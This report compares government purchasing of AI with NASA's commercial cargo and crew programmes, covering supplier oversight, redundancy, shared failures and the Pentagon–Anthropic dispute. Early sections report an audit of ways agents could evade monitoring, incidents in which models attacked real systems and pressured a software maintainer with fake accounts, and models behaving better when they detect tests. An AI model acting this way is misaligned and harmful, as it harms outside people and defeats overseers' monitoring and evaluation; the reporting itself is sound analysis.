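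Audits can find problems that published documents miss, if auditors get enough access. Two researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and reports that OpenAI was not monitoring an important type of training when the work began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to that training for its most capable models.

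Few of these arrangements amount to oversight. The European Commission has come closest since August 2026, when it gained powers to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. The US government showed in June that it could use export controls to stop a model, but that is a blunt way to deal with a fault.

An ordinary agency has much less power than either. If it buys a model through a cloud company, it may have no contract with the developer, much as NASA had none with the maker of Orbital's engines. A clause like the one in CRS-2 could require the cloud company to obtain the developer's test results. A single agency may be too small a customer to insist on such a clause, so it would work better in a contract that many agencies share.

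### A product that can act

A cargo craft follows a planned course, and engineers who know its parts can list many of the ways it might fail. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks using software tools. It works out its own steps, so its failures are harder to predict and can affect people who have nothing to do with the purchase.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company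 found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

Government testers had a similar incident in July, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported no resulting harm. Inspecting a model can therefore endanger people outside the test, whereas an engine that explodes on a test stand normally damages only the stand.

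The institute then replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though, when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on a model's answers about how it would behave.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs also more often identified the situation as a test. The models may be safer, or they may behave better when they detect a test. NASA never had this problem with hardware, because inspecting a steel bolt doesn't change the load it can bear.

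Changes are also harder to trace in a model than in SpaceX's software. A programmer can record which lines of code changed and which requirement they serve. Retraining a model can alter billions of numbers, and researchers cannot yet tell what most of those changes do. Better paperwork helped SpaceX satisfy NASA, but an agency using AI would have to retest the model's behaviour with each new version. If the supplier hosts the model, the agency also needs a contract that requires notice of changes.

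### Where the supplier's freedom should end

NASA gave companies wide freedom until their spacecraft came close enough to endanger the station. For an agency using AI, the nearest equivalent is the point at which a model can change something important without a person acting first. A model reaches that point when it can send letters, make payments, delete records or change the settings of a live network on its own, but not when it only drafts letters for staff to check.

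An agency could set requirements for crossing that line, much as NASA did for visiting spacecraft:

- The model has only the permissions that its current task needs.
- The agency records every action in a log that the model cannot alter.
- A person approves any action that the agency could not easily reverse.
- Staff can cut off the model's access at once, and they practise doing so.
- Each new version passes the agency's tests before it receives the old version's permissions.

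An agency controls its own network, so it can enforce most of these rules without seeing the supplier's secrets. It could start with a short list and add to it after each incident. Agencies would have to check the boundary as carefully as the model, since a mistaken internet connection exposed outside systems in Anthropic's tests.

Such an approach zone would not stop a model from doing damage through advice alone, for example by persuading a tired official to reject a valid benefits claim. It also would not have covered the incidents of 2026, which happened during testing, outside any customer's zone. NASA's 444 requirements protected the station, but a regulator was responsible for protecting people living near a launch pad.

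### When the regulator is also a customer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial cargo launches. It considers the risks to public safety, property and national security, while NASA decides whether to trust the rocket with its cargo. Unlike NASA, the FAA doesn't need the flights to carry experiments or feed a crew, so it has less reason to overlook a danger.

NASA's Office of Inspector General reports that the risk NASA would accept could vary with the space station's reserves and the urgency of its research. After other deliveries had restocked the station, NASA could let SpaceX's return to flight slip from January to April 2016, which gave the company more time to make repairs. If supplies had been low, NASA would have been under more pressure to fly sooner. Customers normally make this kind of trade-off, but it would be dangerous for a regulator to make it on behalf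 of the public.

Separating the two roles also causes problems. After Orbital's failure, NASA, the FAA and the company were briefly unsure how to respond and secure the evidence. After SpaceX's failure, the FAA licensed the rocket to fly again before receiving NASA's final report, although FAA officials had been able to attend NASA's meetings. Two agencies can each assume that the other has checked something, so they need to agree in advance on who shares what.

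The United States has no close equivalent of the FAA for AI. The federal government tests models, restricts their export and also buys them. An agency that depends on a model may press other parts of the government to keep it available despite a safety problem. Such dependence does not always prevent a restriction, since the June order restricted Mythos 5 even though parts of the NSA were using it. But the NSA had been using these models for only a few months, and a government that ran its benefits system on one would find such an order much harder to give.

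State regulators are more independent because they do not answer to the federal agencies that buy the models. The European Commission is also independent of most of the governments whose purchases its decisions would affect. The FAA's example suggests that the federal government should give the power to stop a dangerous model to a body that neither buys AI nor promotes its use, and require agencies to share their test results with that body.

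Governments buying AI can adopt part of NASA's approach to inspection. They can give suppliers freedom where a failure would do little damage, require approval where it would do more, and keep licensing for public safety separate from buying. But NASA could rely on light inspection because it usually lost only replaceable goods when a cargo flight failed. An AI model can harm people outside the contract before anyone buys it, and it may behave differently when tested, so a buyer's inspection cannot be the main protection.

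## Several suppliers: how much protection they give

NASA's inspections did not prevent the launch failures of 2014 and 2015, but the station stayed in operation because other craft could still reach it. Under premise 3 of the argument from precedent, a government with several suppliers should likewise be able to carry on when one of them fails. NASA still has two American cargo companies, but both now launch on the same SpaceX rocket, so a single fault could stop them both.

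### What redundancy requires

Redundancy means that a service continues after one of its suppliers fails. Several contracts do not provide it unless three conditions hold at the same time:

- The suppliers fail independently, so whatever stops one leaves another working.
- The working supplier has enough spare capacity to take over.
- The buyer can switch before its reserves run out.

If one of two equal suppliers stops delivering, the other needs enough spare capacity to double its deliveries. When NASA compared bids for CRS-2, it assumed that two companies would each deliver 7,500 kg of pressurised cargo to the station a year. According to figures from NASA's Office of Inspector General, that meant about two flights a year for Cygnus or three for Dragon. If Dragon stopped flying for a year, Cygnus would have to fly about four times, and if Cygnus stopped, Dragon would have to fly about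 six times. With three equal suppliers, the loss of one would require the other two to deliver only 50% more each.

A company cannot double its flights quickly unless it keeps spare rockets and spacecraft, which somebody has to pay for. NASA can wait a while for a replacement flight because the station keeps reserves of food and equipment. A buyer with no reserves would need a supplier that could take over almost at once.

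### How the station got through 2014 to 2016

After Orbital's rocket failed in October 2014, SpaceX kept delivering until its own rocket failed in June 2015. Orbital did not resume deliveries until December, so for about five months neither company could deliver. The two failures had unrelated causes. A Russian cargo craft had also failed, in April 2015.

Russian and Japanese spacecraft continued to deliver supplies while both American companies were grounded. Orbital's Cygnus spacecraft could fly on another company's rocket, so Orbital bought three Atlas V rockets to launch it while fitting new engines to its own rocket. The first Atlas V launch returned Orbital to service four months before SpaceX resumed deliveries.

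The switch was still slow. Both companies had more spacecraft in production when they failed, yet each needed roughly a year to resume deliveries. With only these two contracts, the station would have gone months without deliveries. NASA also relied on foreign partners, reserves in orbit and a rocket from a company that had no cargo contract. Unlike Dragon, none of the substitutes could return bulky cargo to Earth intact.

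### The third carrier

NASA responded in 2016 by adding a third company, Sierra Nevada, which offered Dream Chaser, a small winged craft that lands on a runway. Sierra Nevada had first designed it to carry astronauts, but NASA chose Boeing and SpaceX for that work in 2014, and Sierra Nevada adapted the design for cargo. It later moved the project into a separate company, Sierra Space.

In 2018 the inspector general's auditors called Dream Chaser the greatest technical and schedule risk in CRS-2. Its first cargo flight was due in September 2020, but it had never flown in space and the company planned no demonstration flight. The company also planned to build only one vehicle, so any serious problem would halt all its deliveries. Company officials said they could build another from spare parts after a failure, but the auditors thought it highly unlikely that they could do so in time.

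Dream Chaser was then delayed for years. It reached the Kennedy Space Center in May 2024 for what Sierra Space called final testing. United Launch Alliance held a place for it on the second flight of its new Vulcan rocket but eventually launched without it, according to Spaceflight Now's *Sierra Space’s Dream Chaser debut mission delayed again*.

In September 2025 NASA and Sierra Space changed the contract so that NASA no longer has to buy a set number of flights. It had previously guaranteed seven, according to NASA, or six, according to the inspector general. Dream Chaser would first make a demonstration flight in late 2026, without visiting the station. NASA's statement presents the demonstration as the company's decision, while SpacePolicyOnline's *Dream Chaser Slips to End of 2026 for Free-Flyer Demo Only* describes it as a NASA requirement. NASA can still order cargo flights if the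 demonstration succeeds.

Dream Chaser has still not flown. Howell (2026), in *Dream Chaser space plane gets landing approval for debut mission in 2027*, reported in November that the FAA had approved its return to Earth. Ruher (2026), in *Après des décennies d'absence, une navette spatiale pourrait faire son retour*, gives spring 2027 as the launch target. The launch also depends on a rocket being available. Sierra Space blamed the slip from late 2025 to late 2026 on launch vehicle availability, and the Vulcan rocket was out of service in October 2026. Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026) reported that the next Vulcan would carry 40 internet satellites for Amazon.

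Dream Chaser has little time left to be useful to the station. NASA has extended the CRS-2 contracts to the end of 2030, but Sierra Space once planned to spend 10 to 12 months examining the vehicle after its first flight. If it keeps to that plan after a launch in spring 2027, deliveries would probably not begin before 2028. Aerospace America reports that some industry observers wonder whether Dream Chaser will ever enter service. George Nield, a former head of the FAA's commercial space office, told the magazine that Sierra Space might do better without the station, because it could design for other customers instead of meeting all of NASA's requirements. If the company took that course, NASA would lose its backup.

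### What a third carrier cost

NASA did not calculate the full cost of choosing three companies before it signed the CRS-2 contracts. It checked only whether the station programme could afford them. The inspector general's auditors later calculated the costs using NASA's own pricing method and found that half of the two-company combinations were several hundred million dollars cheaper than the cheapest three-company option.

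Much of the difference came from lost volume discounts, since splitting the work among three companies gave each one fewer flights a year. Sierra Nevada in particular seems to have offered a large discount that NASA had little chance to use.

Adding a third company also raised NASA's integration payments, which totaled about $700 million across all three companies for preparing and certifying spacecraft. The total included $4.4 million to start work on a second way of attaching Dream Chaser to the station before NASA knew whether the first would work. The auditors expected NASA to have paid Sierra Nevada more than $1.1 billion for integration and four missions by its first launch, then planned for 2020.

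NASA officials accepted that using three companies would cost more, but argued that the extra protection, larger deliveries and second way to bring cargo home were worth it. This was a reasonable judgment in 2016, when both existing suppliers had recently had launch failures. A backup can be worth paying for even if it is never used. But Dream Chaser, which NASA was already paying for, was not ready in 2022 and could not have replaced Dragon or Cygnus if either had stopped flying.

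A demonstration flight before the delivery orders would have reduced this risk. NASA had required demonstrations under COTS but not under CRS-2. The 2025 change added a demonstration, nine years after the award.

### One working supplier for crews

NASA also chose two companies to carry astronauts, which led to a clear case of one supplier rescuing another's customers. Boeing's Starliner had problems on both of its test flights without a crew. On 5 June 2024 it launched with two astronauts, Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams, on a test planned to last about ten days. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and helium leaked from the system that feeds them.

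Starliner managed to dock with the station, but NASA sent it home without its crew three months later. Wilmore and Williams waited for seats on a SpaceX Crew Dragon and landed on 18 March 2025, after 286 days, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). SpaceX provided the backup NASA had wanted from a second supplier. The long delay was tolerable because the crew could wait safely on the station.

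SpaceX can back up Boeing, but Boeing could not rescue a crew if SpaceX failed, because Crew Dragon is the only American craft now able to carry astronauts to the station. NASA and Boeing plan another uncrewed flight in December or January. If it goes well, they hope to fly astronauts in mid-2028, about two years before the station's planned retirement.

NASA therefore keeps buying from SpaceX. On 18 September NASA (2026) announced that it had added three crew flights to the company's contract. The flights cost $946 million and bring the contract's total to $5.92 billion (Wall, 2026). The new flights average about $315 million each, or about $79 million a seat with four people aboard. That is close to the highest price NASA paid Russia for a Soyuz seat, though lower after adjusting for inflation. Without a second working American craft, NASA had no rival offer to compare with SpaceX's price.

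A second supplier can protect a buyer if the first decides to retire its product, as well as if it has an accident. NASA still wants Boeing's capsule even though the International Space Station has few years left. SpaceX intends to phase out Falcon 9 and Dragon eventually, and NASA hopes to send people to commercial stations in the 2030s.

### How many suppliers deliver

The number of companies NASA chooses is a poor guide to how many will provide a service. The table includes the spacesuit and robotic lander projects that The Space Review examined.

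| Programme | Chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COTS cargo development | 3 companies, one of them a replacement | 2 reached the station |
| CRS-1 cargo flights | 2 companies | 2 delivered |
| CRS-2 cargo flights | 3 companies | 2 deliver |
| Commercial crew flights | 2 companies | 1 carries crews regularly |
| Lunar spacesuits | 2 companies | 1 withdrew |
| Small robotic Moon landers | 6 missions reviewed | 1 full success, 2 partial failures, 1 failure, 2 cancellations |

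The cargo and crew programmes paid for work on six new craft: Rocketplane Kistler's K-1, the first Dragon, Cygnus, Dream Chaser, Starliner and the second Dragon, which has crew and cargo versions. Three of the six entered regular service, and SpaceX built two of those three.

Six craft are too few to establish a reliable success rate, but they suggest how a buyer might plan. If each new supplier has an even chance of delivering, a government that picks two has a 25% chance of ending up with two working suppliers. Picking three raises the chance of getting at least two to 50%, and picking four raises it to about 69%. A buyer that needs two suppliers of an unproven product should therefore choose more than two and stop paying those that fall behind. CRS-1 did better because NASA was already paying both companies to develop their craft, though neither had yet flown to the station.

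### Cygnus's rockets

Orbital relied on foreign suppliers for several critical parts of its cargo system, although Cygnus and Dragon looked like separate systems when NASA signed CRS-2. Yuzhmash in Ukraine supplied the first stage of Orbital's Antares rocket, Energomash in Russia supplied the engines, and Thales Alenia built the cargo module in Italy.

The auditors pointed out the political risk in 2018. American sanctions law restricted payments to Russian companies of this kind, and Orbital's deliveries depended on a waiver that was due to end in 2020. Orbital planned to stock up on engines. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put the makers of the stage and its engines on opposite sides of a war. The last Antares of that version flew in August 2023.

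Cygnus then moved to Falcon 9, the rocket that also launches Dragon. Both of its 2026 flights, in April and November, used one. Shortly before the November launch, Dave Schiller of Northrop Grumman told reporters that one Falcon 9 remained available for Cygnus and that the company expected no gap in its launch plans (GeekRadar, *Cygnus has a Falcon 9 ride*, 2026). He gave no date for the first flight of Antares 330, the company's new rocket. Firefly Aerospace, an American company, is developing its first stage and engines. Northrop Grumman is still repairing another Cygnus, which it intends to fly.

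NASA therefore has two American cargo spacecraft but only one American rocket to carry them. If a fault grounded Falcon 9 today, it would halt Dragon, Cygnus and the only American craft that can take astronauts to the station, leaving only the foreign partners' craft. Cygnus moved to another rocket in 2015, but doing so again would require one that was available and suitable.

Launching Cygnus on a competitor's rocket was still better for NASA than leaving it on the ground. Cygnus protects against a fault in Dragon itself, such as a leak or a software error, and buying the launches kept Northrop Grumman's spacecraft business alive. But NASA lost some of the protection it had paid for, even though the number of cargo companies stayed the same.

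### Calculating the effect of shared failures

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several suppliers at once because they share a part, a site or an upstream supplier. Even a modest amount of sharing matters, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose that each supplier is out of action 10% of the time, or about 36 days a year. If two suppliers fail independently, the chance that both are out at a given moment is:

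0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

Now suppose that a fifth of each supplier's outages come from shared causes. Shared events then stop everyone 2% of the time, while separate problems stop each supplier 8% of the time. The buyer has no supplier during a shared event, or when separate problems happen to coincide:

0.02 + (0.08 × 0.08) = 0.0264, or about 2.6%

A third supplier changes only the second part of the sum:

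0.02 + (0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08) = 0.0205, or about 2.1%

These sums ignore a small overlap between shared and separate problems, which hardly affects the results.

| Suppliers | Time with none working, if independent | Time with none working, if a fifth of outages are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 8 | Almost never | 2.0% |

Adding more suppliers cannot reduce the time when all of them are out below 2%. The buyer would do better to reduce the proportion of outages that suppliers share. If only a tenth of outages were shared, two suppliers would both be out 1.8% of the time, less than three suppliers with the original amount of sharing. By this reasoning, NASA could gain more from a separate rocket for Cygnus than from a third cargo craft that also flew on Falcon 9.

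The reliability of the shared part also matters, and sharing a reliable rocket may be better than having a separate unreliable one. If a shared rocket were out of service 1% of the time and each spacecraft had separate problems 5% of the time, both suppliers would be out about 1.25% of the time. Two fully independent suppliers that were each out 10% of the time would both be out 1% of the time, which is only slightly better. Falcon 9 flies far more often than Antares did, which gives SpaceX more chances to find faults and a strong reason to fix them quickly.

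NASA's record was worse than the 10% in the example. From 2014 to 2017, the launch failures kept Orbital from delivering for a little over a quarter of the time and SpaceX for about a fifth. Independent outages of that length would overlap about 5% of the time on average, but these overlapped for about 11%. A single coincidence can easily produce that much overlap, so it is not evidence of a shared cause. Major failures are too rare for their dates alone to reveal shared parts, so a buyer has to look for those parts directly.

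The calculation also assumes that the buyer can switch immediately. If its main supplier has one 36-day outage a year and switching takes 30 days, the buyer goes without service for 30 days, even if seven other suppliers are working.

### The Pentagon's eight agreements

The Pentagon made agreements with four leading AI developers in July 2025, but it depended on Anthropic for its classified systems. In 2026, after a dispute with the company, it could not quickly move that work to another developer.

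In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, promised that the department would never again be "single-threaded with any one model", according to Government Executive's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*.

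Michael explained that adding a model to a classified system takes far more work than running it on a public cloud. Staff cannot open the system to the outside world to make installation easier. They need suitable machines inside the network and security approval for the software that runs on them. They also have to connect the model to the data and tools that people there use, then test whether it works well enough. A developer with an excellent public service may therefore be unable to help for months.

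So an agreement with a developer is more like Sierra Nevada's 2016 award than a spacecraft ready to fly. The eight companies have better prospects than Sierra Nevada did, because most of them already sell working products. But the Pentagon gains a backup for a classified task only when another model is running on the network and the Pentagon's staff know how to use it for that task.

The companies also do different things, so the eight agreements do not provide eight interchangeable frontier models. Oracle's part is mainly to provide cloud computing, while Nvidia is best known for its chips. Reflection, a startup that plans to make open models, was still training them when it leased compute in the summer.

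Rand Waldron, who runs Oracle's cloud business for governments, told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that the Pentagon wants to replace Anthropic with four model providers. He also expects different models to suit different jobs, such as writing code, analysing data and managing supplies. Dividing the work this way would make good use of each model, but it could weaken the protection that comes from having several suppliers. If one model does all the coding and another does all the supply planning, the department has no tested backup for either job, even with four suppliers. Similarly, Cygnus can replace Dragon for deliveries but not for bringing experiments back to Earth.

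The Pentagon is asking cloud companies to make their services work together so it can switch suppliers more easily. It could check its progress by running important tasks on a second model for a few days each year. Staff would find out what breaks while the first model was still available.

Outside classified networks, switching should be much easier. An agency with accounts at two developers can send new work to the second within minutes if its software supports both. It still needs to know that the replacement performs well enough, and instructions that work with one model may work poorly with another. The agency also cannot store an AI service as it could supplies delivered to the station. A benefits office can let applications wait, but it cannot make decisions in advance for people who have not yet applied.

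Spare AI capacity is harder to secure than spare cargo capacity was for NASA. If a large AI developer failed, its business customers would turn to the same few competitors as the government. NASA did not have to compete with such customers for space on another company's cargo craft. An agency could pay to reserve computers for emergencies, but keeping them idle would be expensive.

### Shared chips, clouds and data centres

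Adding companies can even make a service less reliable if it needs all of them. Suppose that the Pentagon uses OpenAI's model through Microsoft's cloud. The two companies then form a single route, and a failure at either closes it. If each were independently out 10% of the time, both would be working only 81% of the time:

0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

The department would be without service 19% of the time, nearly twice as long as with one supplier that did everything itself. A buyer should count the separate routes to a working model, then check what they share.

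| What suppliers share | Who depends on it | How an interruption would spread |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Many developers and clouds use Nvidia's | A halt in sales would slow expansion, while installed machines kept running |
| Clouds | Developers that rent machines from the largest cloud companies | An outage could stop every model at the affected sites within minutes |
| Data centres | Anthropic, Google and Reflection lease compute from SpaceX | A power failure or cancelled lease would remove some of their compute |
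| Classified networks | Every model installed on the same network | A network failure would cut off all of them |
| Government orders | All American developers | An order could remove several companies' models on the same day |

Overlap is likely because the cloud business is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are four of the five companies that held most of the world's AI compute in late 2025. All four are among the Pentagon's eight suppliers, and developers without large data centres of their own have few other places to rent computing power at that scale.

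The chip dependence is less immediate than Cygnus's dependence on Antares. Orbital needed a new rocket stage for every launch, so it could not continue for long after supplies stopped. A data centre can use the same chips for years. Losing a chip supplier would mostly hurt a government that needed more capacity, although a flaw in widely used chip software could cause trouble much sooner.

SpaceX has recently become an important lessor of computing capacity to AI companies. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month. Reflection will pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, after an initial ramp-up period, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*. If the lease runs for its full 42 months, Reflection's payments will total $6.3 billion. Google has a similar agreement and is also likely to spend billions.

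Reflection leases Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre. After the first three months, either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. Compute is scarce, so Reflection might struggle to find as many chips elsewhere in that time. Losing the lease while it is still training its models would delay them. If Reflection later served government users from the same site, losing the lease could interrupt those users' work, and they would have no contract with SpaceX under which to object. An agency that already held Reflection's weights could run the model on other machines.

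The three tenants depend on the leases to different degrees. Google owns a great deal of compute and could probably cope with losing a SpaceX site far more easily than Reflection could. To judge the risk, a government would need to know how much of each supplier's service runs at these sites, and whether the government's own work runs there.

These companies also have financial ties. Nvidia has invested $800 million in Reflection, which is leasing Nvidia chips that SpaceX bought. If investors lost confidence in AI, Reflection could lose funding, SpaceX could lose rent and Nvidia could lose sales, so several suppliers could run into trouble together without any technical fault.

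The company that carries NASA's cargo and astronauts is thus also one of the Pentagon's eight AI suppliers, and it leases compute to two of the others. A rocket fault or a data-centre power failure would affect only one side of the company, but bankruptcy, a change of strategy or a serious dispute with the government could affect both. Officials who check for shared risks separately in space and in AI could miss the risks that span both.

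The government itself can disrupt access to several suppliers at once, as it did in June, when its actions kept most buyers abroad from the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The protection half of premise 3 partly applies to AI. Other suppliers kept the station going in 2015 and brought Boeing's astronauts home, and a second AI developer can protect an agency from many failures at the first. Governments also have an advantage over NASA because several frontier developers already exist. But a second developer provides this protection only if its models are installed and tested for the same work, have enough compute available, and share few points of failure with the first developer's. The Pentagon's eight agreements are a start, but they do not yet provide eight layers of protection.

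## Dependence: who can stop whom

Premise 4 of the argument from precedent begins with the claim that governments come to depend on the suppliers they pay. Two disputes are a good test of that claim. In early 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with several AI developers but depended on one of them, Anthropic, for its classified work. When the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out, the department needed about seven months to remove the company's Claude models. NASA had faced a more alarming prospect in June 2025, when Elon Musk said SpaceX would retire the only American spacecraft able to carry astronauts to the station.

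### What counts as dependence

A customer depends on a supplier if replacing it would be slow, expensive or disruptive to the customer's work. Suppliers can depend on customers in the same way. In a dispute, the side that could more easily replace the other usually has the stronger position.

Reliance only means using a supplier a lot. An office that buys all its paper from one shop relies on that shop, but could switch to another the next day. Market concentration means how few companies sell a product. In early 2026, the Pentagon could have chosen among several frontier developers, yet it depended on Anthropic because it had built its classified AI work around Claude. A buyer in a more concentrated market, with only two developers, would be less dependent if it kept both companies' models installed and tested.

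### Hold-up and incomplete contracts

The economist Oliver Williamson explained how a buyer with many suppliers to choose from can lose that choice after signing a contract. Both sides make relationship-specific investments, which are worth much less with any other partner. For example, NASA had to certify Dragon for flights near the station. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for a top-secret clearance, and Anthropic built special versions of Claude for national security work. Either side can then demand better terms because the other can't switch quickly, which economists call hold-up.

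Suppose that an agency pays $4 million a year for a model, and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. The agency expects to need the service for three more years, and switching would cost $6 million in security approvals, software and training. When the price next comes up for negotiation, the current supplier could raise it by as much as:

$6 million ÷ 3 years = $2 million a year

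Above that, the agency would save money by switching. If switching would also disrupt $3 million worth of work, the supplier could add $3 million a year, a 75% increase, even though an equally good rival exists.

A contract can't fully prevent hold-up, because nobody can foresee every circumstance and specify what each side must do in it clearly enough for a court to enforce. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) therefore treats ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The US government could decide when to retire the Shuttle because NASA owned it, whereas SpaceX owns Dragon and can decide how long to keep it in service once its contracts end. The theory also predicts that a party that fears hold-up will invest too little. For example, an agency might refuse to redesign its work around an AI model it could lose, even if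 the redesign would save money.

Hart later applied these ideas to public services with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) argues that private contractors have a stronger incentive than public employees to cut costs, including by lowering quality in ways the contract does not cover. The three economists thought the case for contracting out was strong for rubbish collection and weapons production, but that the government should run foreign policy, the police and the armed forces itself.

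Cargo delivery suits contracting out fairly well because NASA can weigh what arrives, although SpaceX's use of an industrial-grade bolt in 2015 looks like the kind of cost-cutting the theory warns about. Military AI is harder to classify. Building a model resembles weapons production, but the supplier can attach conditions to the model's use and change how the next version behaves, while a missile maker doesn't normally have a say in where the army fires its missiles. This gives the AI supplier some influence over work that the three economists would have left to the government. However, their theory is about cost-cutting, and Anthropic didn't limit military use to save money.

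### Musk's threat to retire Dragon

The Dragon dispute grew out of a quarrel over President Trump's main spending bill and had nothing to do with the station. Musk left a temporary government post at the end of May 2025 and within days was attacking the bill. On 5 June Trump posted that the government could save billions by ending its subsidies and contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon immediately. Several hours later, a user of his social network, X, urged both men to cool off. Musk called this good advice and withdrew the threat (Dinner 2025, *Elon Musk says SpaceX could begin 'decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft'*).

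When Musk threatened to decommission Dragon, one of the capsules was at the station, waiting to take its crew home. AP (2025) noted that Russia's Soyuz was the only other craft that could carry people there. Under a barter arrangement, each Soyuz launch had one seat for a NASA astronaut. Russia had also cut back Soyuz production, so relying on it alone would have reduced the station's work to a bare minimum, according to *Musk Threatens to Decommission Dragon Amid Feud with Trump*. NASA had also hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring the station down at the end of its life.

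Nobody outside SpaceX knows whether Musk meant it. Abandoning flights that NASA had already ordered would probably have breached the company's contracts. It would also have put at risk much of SpaceX's other government work, including launches for NASA and the Pentagon and satellite communications for the military. Williamson compared such relationships to an exchange of hostages, in which each side cooperates because the other could hurt it. That may be why the quarrel over Dragon ended so quickly, though a few social media posts are weak evidence for any explanation.

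NASA and Pentagon officials then urged SpaceX's competitors to speed up their own rockets and spacecraft. Eighteen months later, neither Dream Chaser nor Starliner is in service, and NASA still buys crew flights from SpaceX. The government had learned how much it depended on SpaceX, but it could not shorten the years needed to develop a replacement.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to.

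In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who leads the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

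Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. Or he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put government orders first. The California court later observed that one threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other implied it was essential.

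Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove the company's products.

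The negotiations had not quite ended by 4 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo describing Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat.

### What each side wanted to control

The two sides disagreed about who should have the final say, though both said they did not want the prohibited uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

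The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it may do, and that a contractor should not add other limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that commanders face when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael gave an example from a December 2025 meeting, where he understood Anthropic's leaders to say that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. A buyer in that position would have to negotiate when delay would be most harmful.

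Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The executive had made the comment to another software company, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a legal use could still be harmful. The company pointed out that the two limits had been in its terms all along, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

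An "all lawful uses" term lets the customer make every later decision within the law, whereas Anthropic's terms kept two kinds of decision for the supplier. In Grossman and Hart's language, the dispute was over who held the rights the contract left open. The Pentagon's argument is strongest where the law is clear and officials answer to elected politicians for following it, while Anthropic's is strongest where the technology has changed faster than the law, as may have happened with surveillance.

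Anthropic had no practical way to enforce its limits on models it had already supplied, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The Pentagon could have kept using Claude for a prohibited purpose, though that would have broken the terms. SpaceX had much more direct control, since it could have stopped flying.

### Two courts, two answers

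Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not first given it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

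The government did not persuade the judge that Anthropic might sabotage its models. The Pentagon first warned that the company could switch off Claude during an operation. When the evidence showed that it could not, government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it, and the government had not explained why those tests would miss a problem.

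The case before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It concerned the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

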